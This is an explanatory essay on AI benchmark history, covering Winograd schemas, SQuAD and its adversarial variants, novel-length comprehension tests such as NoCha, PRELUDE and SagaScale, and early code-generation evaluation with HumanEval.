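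The gap lasted about two years. By 2021 a model had scored 91 percent on WinoGrande, but Kocijan and colleagues saw little matching progress in common sense. They also found faults in the test. The filter had often removed only one sentence of a pair, so more than half of the remaining sentences no longer had a partner to protect against clues in the shared words. Some questions were also bad. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the program has to say whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

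### Explaining the 90 percent

Davis and Morgenstern, who helped design the Winograd Schema Challenge, also helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They think the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed as a test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a program would have to do the same, but they didn't know what other methods could achieve.

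Two of the known shortcuts are easy to measure. The first is word association, which the rules had not fully excluded. In a sentence about a tree that crashes through a roof, "repaired" goes with "roof" and "removed" goes with "tree". Human annotators found 37 such sentences among the 273. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent, so association alone explains little of the result.

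Contamination could explain more. The sentences had been online since about 2011, and *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts showing that 58 percent of them appeared in one large public collection of training text and around 30 percent in another. A program that had memorised the answers to 30 percent and guessed the rest would score 65 percent, and one that had memorised 58 percent would score 79 percent. These scores are probably too high, because a web page may contain the sentence without the answer. Models had most likely learned something about how such sentences usually continue, which helped them with sentences that weren't in their training text.

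Whether that amounts to common sense depends on what else a model can do with it. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a person uses the facts behind the trophy sentence to pack a container, follow a video of someone packing one, or program a robot to do it. At the time, systems that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for their choice. Translation programs also still had trouble with the kind of sentence that had worried Bar-Hillel. German uses different words for "it" for a shovel and a rake, and a 2021 study found that translation programs often chose the wrong one. These were not the programs that had scored 90 percent, but their errors show that the result had changed little in practice.

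Bar-Hillel's claim about computers has held up less well than his claim about the task. Training on text gave language models much of the knowledge that the universal encyclopedia would have contained, although nobody wrote that encyclopedia by hand.

### Questions about a paragraph

The best-known test with passage questions is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The workers wrote up to five questions per paragraph and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. The researchers asked them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting to encourage this. For example, one question is what causes precipitation to fall. The answer is "gravity", from the paragraph's phrase "falls under gravity".

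Because every answer is a piece of the paragraph, a program can mark the test. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are word for word the same as a worker's, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlap:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the program's words that are in the worker's answer, and R is the share of the worker's words that are in the program's answer. Suppose the worker highlighted "monsoon trough" and the program answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Ignoring "the", two of the program's four words match, so P is 0.5 and R is 1. The answer gets an F1 of 0.67 but no credit for exact match.

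The first serious attempt, a statistical model with hand-designed features, had an F1 of 51 percent. In January 2018, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba got an exact-match score of 82.44 percent, compared with 82.304 percent for people. SiliconANGLE's *Thanks to Alibaba and Microsoft, AI can now beat humans at reading* (2018) reported that Microsoft announced a score of 82.65 percent a day later. Other headlines were similar, including Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

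The human figure measured how often workers' answers matched word for word, not how well people can read. Several workers had answered each question in the test set, and the researchers treated one worker's answer as the human's and checked whether it matched any of the others. Most mismatches were over inessential words, as in the monsoon example, rather than facts. The workers were also in a hurry, since the recommended pace was five questions in two minutes. With partial credit, the human score was 91.2 percent.

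Models had a further advantage in exact match because they could train on more than 87,000 examples of what workers had highlighted, which is a good way to learn where workers tend to begin and end an answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, accepted that the original method had probably underestimated human performance. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubted that a machine could do better than people on such a test, because people define which answers are correct, but he was impressed that the models had matched the human score (O'Brien, 2018, *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*).

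O'Brien also described a mistake that few careful readers would make. Asked which Carolina Panthers player had the most interceptions in the 2015 season, Microsoft's model named Josh Norman, who had four, instead of Kurt Coleman, who had seven. According to Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), the test's creator said that even elementary-school reading exercises were harder than the test.

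### One added sentence

Six months before the headlines, Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) had shown how fragile such scores were. Jia and Liang ended a paragraph with an extra sentence that looked like an answer to the question but was about something else.

A program drafted each sentence. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign" so that the new sentence would not contradict the right answer. It then made up an answer of the same general type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to state that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Online workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that still conflicted with the right answer.

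In another example, the question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. One of the best models correctly answered John Elway. When the paragraph ended with an added sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered Jeff Dean.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models, trying up to five added sentences per question and keeping whichever lowered the score most. The models' average F1 score fell from 75 to 36 percent. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 percent on the same test, largely because five attempts gave them more chances to make a mistake. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29 on average.

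The models evidently selected text that was the right type of answer and had many of the question's words around it. In an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph, this usually finds the right place. The method was reasonable for the test as written, since SQuAD guaranteed that the paragraph contained an answer and a model never had to check whether it did.

In SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang removed the guarantee that the passage answers every question. They had workers write 53,775 questions that the passage doesn't answer, although it contains something that looks like an answer. A model therefore has to decide when not to answer. The best model they tried had an F1 of 66.3 percent, compared with 89.5 percent for people. A program that never answered would have scored 48.9 percent.

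### What should a reading test ask?

SQuAD 2.0 and WinoGrande are both harder versions of tests that models had beaten. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, argued that making tests harder was the wrong approach. They compared it to training as a sprinter by doing whatever exercises in the gym look hard. Some will help, but nobody has worked out what a sprinter needs.

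They argue that test designers should first decide what a reader ought to know after reading a given kind of text, and then ask about all of it. Otherwise, people write questions they find interesting and leave out facts that seem too obvious to ask about, so a machine that has missed those facts can still get a high score. Exams designed for people have the same gap, as Davis pointed out when discussing Aristo.

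For stories, Dunietz and colleagues proposed four groups of questions, based on research into what human readers keep track of:

- where people and things are, and how this changes
- what happens, and in what order
- how one event physically leads to another
- how beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to actions

Suppose a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. A reader should be able to infer that Rover ends up in the house, and that he went back in to stay dry because dogs mostly dislike getting wet. Dunietz and colleagues regard the four groups, which leave out things like a story's message, as a minimum.

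Researchers wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two short stories from an existing reading test. XLNet, a leading language model of the time, had scored about 82 percent on the existing test. It got 37 percent on the new questions, while random guessing would get 15 percent and people got 96 percent. Each question also had at least one reworded version. When XLNet had to answer every version correctly, its score dropped to 20 percent, while people still got 93 percent.

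The experiment was small, with two stories and one model, and the wrong options were designed to mislead a program that matches words. So part of the drop may come from the kind of difficulty that Dunietz and colleagues advised against relying on. The argument for defining comprehension doesn't depend on the result, though. If nobody has said what a reader should know, a high score can't show that a machine knows it, however hard the questions were.

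### Later models and the repaired tests

One reply to critics is that later models passed the repaired tests too. By the end of 2019, the best models had overtaken people on SQuAD 2.0, and models later closed most of the gap with people on WinoGrande. Each repair had removed a shortcut that critics blamed for the earlier scores. If models had depended entirely on those shortcuts, their scores on the repaired tests should have stayed close to chance.

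How much this reply proves depends on how the models were trained. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang noted that models trained on examples with the added sentence were no longer easily fooled by such examples. These models may have learned to read more carefully, or only to ignore the last sentence. Training also made a large difference on WinoGrande, where RoBERTa scored 59 percent after training on 640 questions and 79 percent after training on about 41,000. People need no such practice. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent with only a few examples in its instructions, which is better evidence of a general skill.

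Newer variations still lower scores, at least for small models. Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande's sentences so that the gap to fill came at the end. All ten models they compared scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78 to 70 percent. Further tests suggested that memorised questions contributed little to the original scores.

Some of the drop may come from the scoring. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words after each option. In the reworded ones nothing follows the option, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, and a model may give a name a higher probability just because it is common. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026.

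Developers now rarely report either test for their best models, so it is hard to say exactly how those models would do on the adversarial versions. It would be surprising if they mistook Champ Bowl XXXIV for Super Bowl XXXIII. It is more doubtful that they would answer consistently, as the repeated attempts in *Humanity's First Exam* showed, although most of the errors there came from misreading pictures, not text.

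Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of small, similar questions can test common sense properly. They suggest having a machine read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, even if that means giving up automatic marking. This is closer to a book-length test.

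## Following the plot of a whole novel

Researchers have been trying to build programs that understand stories since the 1970s. Stories are harder to understand than single sentences because the reader has to work out how one event leads to another, often without being told. The early programs could follow only short stories on subjects their programmers had prepared for. Some language models can now take in a whole novel at once, and researchers have built several tests to measure how much of it they follow.

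### Scripts

Roger Schank, who led much of the early work at Yale, was interested in what people understand without being told. *Language and Memory* (Schank, 1980) gives the example of someone who is offered a piece of chocolate and replies, "I just had an ice cream cone." To work out that this means no, a program has to infer that the person would eat the chocolate, that eating it would satisfy them, and that the ice cream has already done so.

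An early program called MARGIE made every inference of this kind that it could. Each inference led to several more, and MARGIE had great difficulty with anything longer than a sentence, as Dyer (1982) explains in *In-Depth Understanding*.

*Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced scripts, which limited the number of inferences. A script is a fixed sequence of actions for a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, people sit down, order, eat, tip, pay and leave. Schank and Abelson's program SAM matched a story to a script and used the script to fill in the missing steps. In one of Dyer's examples, John goes to a restaurant, orders lobster from the waitress, leaves a big tip and goes home. SAM answered that John ate lobster and that the waitress brought it to him, although the story states neither.

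SAM's scripts left out people's reasons, such as why the waitress in the restaurant script brings the food. SAM therefore couldn't follow characters who departed from a script for reasons of their own. A later program, PAM, worked from goals instead. In one story, Willa is hungry, picks up the Michelin Guide and gets into her car. PAM had no script for this, but it had general rules: eating satisfies hunger, restaurants serve food, the guide lists restaurants, and driving is a way to reach a restaurant. It chained these rules together to explain Willa's actions.

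Dyer's own program, BORIS, combined scripts and goals with knowledge about emotions and relationships. Its main example is a five-paragraph story about a lawyer, Richard, whose old roommate Paul is facing a divorce. Richard nearly runs over an old man on his way to meet Paul for lunch. Richard gets drunk, spills coffee on Paul and drives him home to change. They find Paul's wife, Sarah, there with another man, which ruins her case. BORIS could answer that Richard spilled the coffee because he was drunk, and that he congratulated Paul because Paul had won the divorce case.

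Dyer also listed what a reader of this story has to infer, including that the letter Richard receives is from Paul, that Richard is the lawyer Paul hopes will help him, and that Sarah is having an affair. When Paul "nearly had a heart attack", readers take this to mean surprise because they have guessed what he saw. To understand why Paul walks into the bedroom, they have to know that people keep their clothes there.

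Dyer's group had to encode all this knowledge by hand, as Project Halo's teams later did for chemistry. BORIS therefore handled only a few complicated stories and was far from being able to follow a whole novel. Dyer wrote that, at the time, only people could understand and appreciate complex narratives.

By then Schank had also changed his mind about scripts. Psychologists had found that people mix up their memories of stories about visits to the dentist and visits to the doctor, which would be odd if each kind of visit had its own script. Schank concluded that people put together a dentist script when they need it, from more general knowledge about things like waiting rooms and paying professionals, rather than keeping one ready-made. This helps to explain how readers cope with new situations, but it gave programmers even more to encode.

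### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that even perfect answers wouldn't show that a program had understood a story. He took Schank's programs as his example. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers will say no, although the story doesn't mention this, and Schank's programs could give the same answer. Searle was attacking what he called "strong AI", the view that such a program literally understands the story.

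Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers, but he doesn't know this. If the rules are good enough, his answers will be as good as a native speaker's. He still won't understand a word, or even know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand the story either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

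A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics could say that he would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the only reason to believe this was that the Chinese answers were right, and whether right answers are enough to show understanding was the point in dispute. But he also assumed that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does, and his critics reject that assumption.

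Searle's argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant it to show conclusively that no digital computer could understand language or think. If Searle is right, no reading test is enough to show understanding in his sense, however long the story or hard the questions.

Following the plot of a whole novel could still be a good marker task for AGI, because AGI is defined by what a machine can do. A program that answered questions about any novel as well as a careful reader would have a very general ability, whether or not it understood the novel in Searle's sense.

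A weaker version of the objection does matter for testing. SAM could answer questions about restaurants because someone had written a restaurant script, so its right answers were no evidence that it could follow a story about anything else. Testers can avoid this problem by using stories that nobody has prepared the program for.

### Marcus and Davis's criterion

In 2022, the scientist and author Gary Marcus worked with Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, on a list of tasks for testing claims of AGI. One was to read novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts and motivations, with answers that "go beyond the literal text" and show real understanding. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published the list in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, as part of a bet they offered Musk.

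Following the plot of a whole novel is a much better test than answering questions about short passages, because a program can't find a character's motive by looking for a sentence with the right words in it. But the criterion is vague about which novels to use, how many answers have to be right, and who decides whether an answer about a motive is correct. Careful readers can disagree about why a character did something. People also forget most of a novel within a few years, so a human baseline depends on how recently they read it.

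### What makes a novel hard

The most obvious difficulty is length. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) describes NoCha ("a Novel Challenge"), a test in which models judge whether claims about a book are true. The 67 books averaged about 98,600 words, or 127,000 tokens. Some of the models' mistakes show difficulties other than length.

Pieces of evidence for a single fact may be hundreds of pages apart. In Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, Emily is pregnant in 1966, and either of two men could be the father. In the part set in the present, one of the men, John, tells the heroine that he is her grandfather. Her mother was Emily's baby, so John must have been the father. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rejected the claim that the child was John's, on the grounds that the book never said so explicitly.

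Authors also leave readers to judge characters by what they do. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, a ghost plays music to cheer the heroine up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim describing the ghost as benevolent because the text didn't describe it as entirely benevolent.

Characters' beliefs can change, so a reader has to remember who believed what at each point. In a mystery by Benjamin Stevenson, a publisher apologises to the narrator for a bad review that he thinks one of his authors wrote. The narrator's agent turns out to be responsible for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o used this later discovery to reject a true claim about why the publisher had apologised, confusing what was true with what the publisher believed.

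Characters and narrators can also mislead the reader. In Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, a man lies about a woman's disappearance, and GPT-4o quoted the lie as evidence of what had happened.

Testing with famous novels also risks a form of contamination. A model may have trained on the full text of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, along with many summaries and essays about it, and so be able to answer questions without reading the book. Changing the names doesn't reliably prevent this. ∞Bench, an earlier test, changed them, but when Karpinska and colleagues showed excerpts to GPT-4 Turbo, it recognised the original novels and identified the changed names.

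NarrativeQA, a 2018 test with open questions about stories, shows how large the effect can be. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 100 of the test's questions. The model scored 36.1 without any text and 35.9 with 20 passages from the book, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to help find those passages. What it knew about the stories evidently came mostly from memory. People scored 64.3.

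### Finding one sentence in a long text

When models with long context windows appeared, developers often tested them with the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a sentence in a long text and asks a question about it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100 percent on a version with 128,000 tokens, but only 40.2 percent on NoCha, where guessing would score 25 percent. Command R, a model with freely downloadable weights, scored 98 percent on the needle test and 19.6 percent on NoCha.

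The needle test is easier because the hidden sentence usually has nothing to do with the text around it, so it stands out. It also contains the whole answer, so the model can ignore everything else. A person could pass by scanning each page for the odd sentence, without following the story.

Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable even on simple tasks as the input grew. Chroma sells a database for finding relevant passages, so it has an interest in this result, but the result fits what Karpinska and colleagues found with collections of short stories. They asked models the same questions twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection. The two Gemini models they tested were much less affected.

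### How NoCha works

Karpinska and colleagues chose 63 books from 2023 and 2024 to avoid ones that models had memorised, and added four classics. They recruited 23 people who had already read recent novels, which was much cheaper than paying people to read them. The readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about the books, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. One pair on the NoCha website is about whether a character called Nusis can work out what kind of portal a key opens. She can't, because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

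Other people who had read the same books then checked 152 of the claims and agreed with the original labels on 148, or 97.4 percent. Readers also looked at 121 of the pairs to see how much of the book each one depended on. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4 percent, a longer passage for 39.7 percent, and the remaining 47.9 percent required reasoning over the whole book.

Each model received the full text of a book and one claim. It had to explain its reasoning and then answer true or false. The researchers gave credit for a pair only if the model got both claims right. If a model has probability p of being right about any one claim, and its errors are independent, then

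P(both claims right) = p²

A model that judges 80 percent of single claims correctly would therefore get 64 percent of pairs right, and one that guesses would get 25 percent. A model that always answers "true" would judge half of the claims correctly but get no pairs right.

The human figure of 97.4 percent is for single claims, so it isn't directly comparable with the models' scores on pairs. By the same formula, it corresponds to about 95 percent of pairs.

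### What the models scored on NoCha

GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8 percent of pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4 percent, Gemini Pro 1.5 got 48.1 percent, and none of the five models with downloadable weights did better than guessing. These scores cover different sets of books because GPT-4o was tested only on the 617 pairs whose books fit in its context window, and the Gemini models rejected some books, probably for copyright reasons. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models completed, GPT-4o still led, with 58.2 percent.

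According to the published counts, GPT-4o got both claims right in 344 of the 617 pairs and both wrong in only 15. In the other 258 pairs, or 42 percent, it gave both claims the same label, either accepting two claims that contradict each other or rejecting both. If each claim had been scored separately, GPT-4o would have received half marks for these pairs and scored 77 percent overall.

The six commercial models did worse when they needed more of the book. Together they got 59.8 percent of the pairs right when the answer depended on one or two sentences, 47.6 percent when it depended on a longer passage, and 41.6 percent when it depended on the whole book. The first figure is rough because it comes from only about 15 pairs, but the models still did far worse on those pairs than on the needle test, which also requires finding a sentence or two.

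Accuracy also varied by genre. The models got 56.4 percent of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8 percent for contemporary fiction and 38.8 percent for fantasy and other speculative fiction. A model can often guess what happened in a realistic novel from what it knows about the world, but it has to learn the rules of an invented world from the book. Speculative novels also tend to be longer, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the models did better on the historical novels than on the shorter contemporary ones.

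A correct label didn't always mean the model had followed the plot. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read. Among correctly labelled claims, 17 percent of Claude 3 Opus's explanations contained errors, as did 22 percent of GPT-4o's and 66 percent of Gemini Flash 1.5's. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about *Safe and Sound* but supported its answer with a made-up quotation in which a man grabs the narrator by the neck, which doesn't happen in the book.

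### Searching instead of reading

A program may not need to read the whole book if it can find the right passages. Karpinska and colleagues tested this with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. They split each book into excerpts of about 285 words and gave GPT-4o only the excerpts that best matched the claim.

With 5 excerpts, GPT-4o got 28.2 percent of pairs right, barely better than guessing. It got 44.1 percent with 25 excerpts and 49.7 percent with 50. The 50 excerpts made up only 17 percent of the book on average, but GPT-4o's score with them was slightly better than Claude 3 Opus's with whole books. On the pairs that all the commercial models completed, GPT-4o got 51.0 percent with 50 excerpts and 58.2 percent with the full text, so reading the rest of the book helped only a little.

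Search worked best for claims that depended on one or two sentences. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 73.3 percent of these pairs right, and 41.4 percent of those that depended on the whole book. One would expect this gap, because a search for words in the claim won't find a clue that uses different words. The excerpts were also ordered by relevance rather than by their place in the story, which makes it harder to tell what happened first.

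With few excerpts, GPT-4o also tended to reject claims it couldn't confirm. Given 5 excerpts, it correctly rejected 90 percent of the false claims but accepted only 34 percent of the true ones, so its accuracy on false claims alone would overstate how well it read.

### Prequels to famous books

NoCha's method becomes less effective over time, because new novels eventually enter training data, along with reviews and summaries. Yu and colleagues designed PRELUDE to work even for books a model already knows. The model reads a short invented account of a character's earlier life and decides whether it is consistent with the book. Since the account is new, the model can't have memorised the answer.

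The researchers had GPT-4o and another model, DeepSeek-R1, write these prequels for supporting characters in 13 books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Rebecca*. Four people who had read the books several times then labelled 795 of them as consistent or contradictory. Some are easy to check. One says Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, was born in London, but the novel says Cambridge. Most are harder, and 88 percent require evidence from more than one part of the book.

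In another example, the claim is that Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, once studied an ancient Indian medical text in Goa. No sentence in the novel rules this out. The annotators called it a contradiction because Faria never shows expertise in medicine and doesn't speak Hindi. Another reader might not find that conclusive, and this kind of ambiguity caused some of the disagreements between annotators.

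Three new readers, who also knew the books, got 82 percent of a sample of 100 right, where guessing would give 50 percent. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 68.7 percent. People had an F1 score of 81.7 and the best model had 65.0, averaged over the two labels so that a model couldn't do well by favouring one of them.

The gap was wider when the researchers also checked the reasoning. People gave a right answer with valid reasoning 79 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than a third of Gemini's right answers came with flawed reasoning. OpenAI's Deep Research, a service that searches the web and writes reports, had a lower accuracy than Gemini, at 63 percent, but it gave a right answer with valid reasoning more often, 51 percent of the time.

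These results don't show how well a model does after reading a whole novel, because no model in the experiment was given one. The models had to rely on memory, web searches or 40 retrieved passages. The passages totaled about 20,000 tokens, around 5 percent of the average book's 408,000, while the people had read the whole book. This difference must explain some of the gap, but it doesn't explain the models' faulty reasoning about what they did know.

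The passages didn't consistently help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.7 to 63.3 percent when it had them. Models given the passages tended to reject prequels that people accepted, because of minor or debatable inconsistencies.

Yu and colleagues also reported that models had largely conquered the public part of NoCha, which consists of out-of-copyright classics. GPT-4o labelled 80.2 percent of its claims correctly without seeing the books' text, compared with 97 percent for people. "Largely conquered" seems too strong, because this score is for single claims and corresponds to only about 64 percent of pairs. The score also reflects what models remember about famous books rather than how well they read. NoCha's private part uses recent novels to avoid this problem.

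### Whole novels in SagaScale

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 103 whole novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens, about twice as long as the books in NoCha.

Models wrote the questions too, which made the test much cheaper to build. DeepSeek-R1 wrote questions and answers from a section of a book's article on Wikipedia, or on its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike, and related passages from the book. The article section helped it write questions about the wider plot, which it might not have managed from isolated passages. A second model then checked each answer on the web. When the researchers checked 100 of the final questions by hand, all were answerable from the book and 95 were completely correct.

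To remove questions that models could answer from memory, the researchers asked four leading models every question without giving them the book, and dropped any question that at least one model got right. All the checks together reduced 11,584 questions to 1,124, and this filter removed most of the questions that were cut. On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7 percent without the book.

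The filter makes it practical to use famous books, but it also changes what the test measures. It removes questions about the best-known parts of a plot and any that a model can guess, so the remaining questions probably lean towards details that few people write about. A model may also remember the rest of the book, which would make those details easier to find and understand, so an unfamiliar novel would be a cleaner test.

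Du and colleagues compared three ways of using a book. In the first, a program searched once and gave the model the three most relevant passages, which came to about 1,500 tokens. In the second, the model could search up to eight times, using what it had found to decide what to look for next. In the third, it received the whole novel. These are some of the scores, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

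| Model | Context window (tokens) | One search | Repeated searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 1 million | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 million | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 200,000 | 47.6 | 64.8 | 13.9 |

Claude Opus 4's score of 13.9 percent is a poor measure of how well it reads, because most of the novels were too long for its context window and the researchers counted every question about those novels as a failure. When the models used repeated searches, it scored highest.

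With one search, all the models scored between 43.5 and 52.3 percent, because even a strong model can't answer if the search misses the right passage. Repeated searches helped most models, and at least one model solved 72.6 percent of the questions that none had solved with a single search. But the best models with large context windows did even better with the whole book.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.6 percent is the best evidence here that a model can use a whole novel. The control suggested earlier for textbook chapters compares scores with and without the text. Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored the full 11.7 percent without the book, reading it would have gained the model 77 percent of the possible improvement:

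(0.796 − 0.117) / (1 − 0.117) ≈ 0.77

Its accuracy also stayed about the same for longer books, while the other models with large context windows became less accurate. But SagaScale has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how close the model's score is to a careful reader's. Its questions have short, objective answers, so it leaves out many of the questions about motive that Marcus and Davis had in mind.

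### Separating length from difficulty

A long novel may be hard to follow because of its length or because its plot is complicated. Fiction.liveBench separates the two by using several versions of the same story, which comparing different books can't do. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a website where writers share their work. The versions of each story range from almost the shortest possible to the full original, and all of them include the details needed to answer the questions.

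The questions are about the order of events, what characters know and think, and what the text implies. If a model can answer from the short version but not from the original, it can make the inference but can't find or keep track of the evidence in a longer text. If it fails with both versions, length isn't the problem. The test has only 36 questions, so a single answer changes the score by almost 3 percentage points.

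### Current models and the pass mark

The published scores for NoCha, PRELUDE and SagaScale are for models from 2024 and 2025. They don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading models of late 2026, so they don't establish whether today's models meet Marcus and Davis's criterion. Today's models very likely do better than the ones tested, but their SagaScale scores may not be able to rise much higher, because about 5 percent of the benchmark's questions seem to contain errors.

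A more convincing test would apply the design suggested for textbook chapters to unpublished novels, with questions about plot and motive. Several people who had read the book would mark the answers without knowing whether a model or a person wrote them. They would also check the explanations, since both NoCha and PRELUDE found right answers with wrong explanations.

Someone would still have to decide what "reliably" means. A model that gets each question right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, will get all of a set of 20 right only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A person with the 97.4 percent accuracy of NoCha's readers would do so only 59 percent of the time. It would be fairer to ask whether the model makes more mistakes than readers do, and whether a person who had followed the story could make the same ones, than to expect a perfect score.

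## Writing short programs and repairing existing software

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant using a compiler, which translates a program from a language people can read into instructions a computer can run. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, thought Fortran, one of the first languages with a compiler, was arguably a greater advance than anything since, because it let many more scientists use computers without hiring a programmer. By 1992 nobody called a compiler automatic programming any more. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Automatic Programming*, the word "automatic" has meant "more automatic than current practice".

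Researchers later used the phrase for the more ambitious goal of having a computer write a program from a description, in ordinary words, of what it should do. Many people thought this would need something like general intelligence, because such descriptions leave so much out.

Rich and Waters argued that no description of a program can be complete, however simple the task, and used a cash machine as their example. A programmer might be told that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and chooses an amount, and that the machine then pays out. This leaves out what should happen if the line to the bank's computer fails halfway through, how long a customer can be kept waiting, how to stop the bank's staff from stealing passwords, and the need for code that is easy to read and change. Human programmers fill such gaps with sensible assumptions, which they can make only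 if they know something about banks. A system that wrote programs for anyone would therefore have to be an expert in every field, and Rich and Waters saw no hint that AI was anywhere near that.

Descriptions of very small programs have gaps too. One of Rich and Waters's examples is a function that reads a base-eight number from text and returns its value, or returns −1 if the text contains no base-eight number. The description doesn't say whether the number can be negative. If it can, −1 could mean either that the text contained −1 or that it contained no number.

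In *Imprecise Program Specification*, Balzer (1975) hoped to have users teach a programming system about their field. The system would build a model of the field from what they told it, ask about anything that seemed missing, and write the program. This might eventually remove the need for programmers, but Balzer expected that users would still have to test the program, since the system might have misunderstood them.

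Programs also have to be exactly right, because a small error usually does more damage in a program than in a translation. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that changing a single character can completely change what a program does, even if it doesn't crash. For example, if a cash machine checks that the amount is less than the balance (<) instead of less than or equal to it (≤), it will work for nearly everyone, but nobody will be able to empty an account.

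### HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the best-known early test of whether language models can program. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to test Codex, a model they had trained on code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work.

HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the model the name of a function and a short description of what it should do, often with examples, and the model has to write the function. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because programmers count positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in even positions. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing problems.

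A program then runs the function on hidden tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs that the model can't see. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the function has to pass all of them. Earlier researchers had often compared a model's code with a reference solution, but two correct programs can look completely different. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

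Codex gives a different answer each time it runs, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, the researchers generate n samples for a problem, count the number c that pass the tests, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples that are all wrong. Suppose 3 of 10 samples are correct. With one attempt, the chance of success is 1 − 7/10, or 30 percent. With five attempts, 21 of the 252 possible choices contain only wrong samples, so the chance is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 percent. The test score is the average over all problems. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem.

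Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt per problem and about 70 percent with 100. GPT-3, which had no special training in code, solved none with one attempt.

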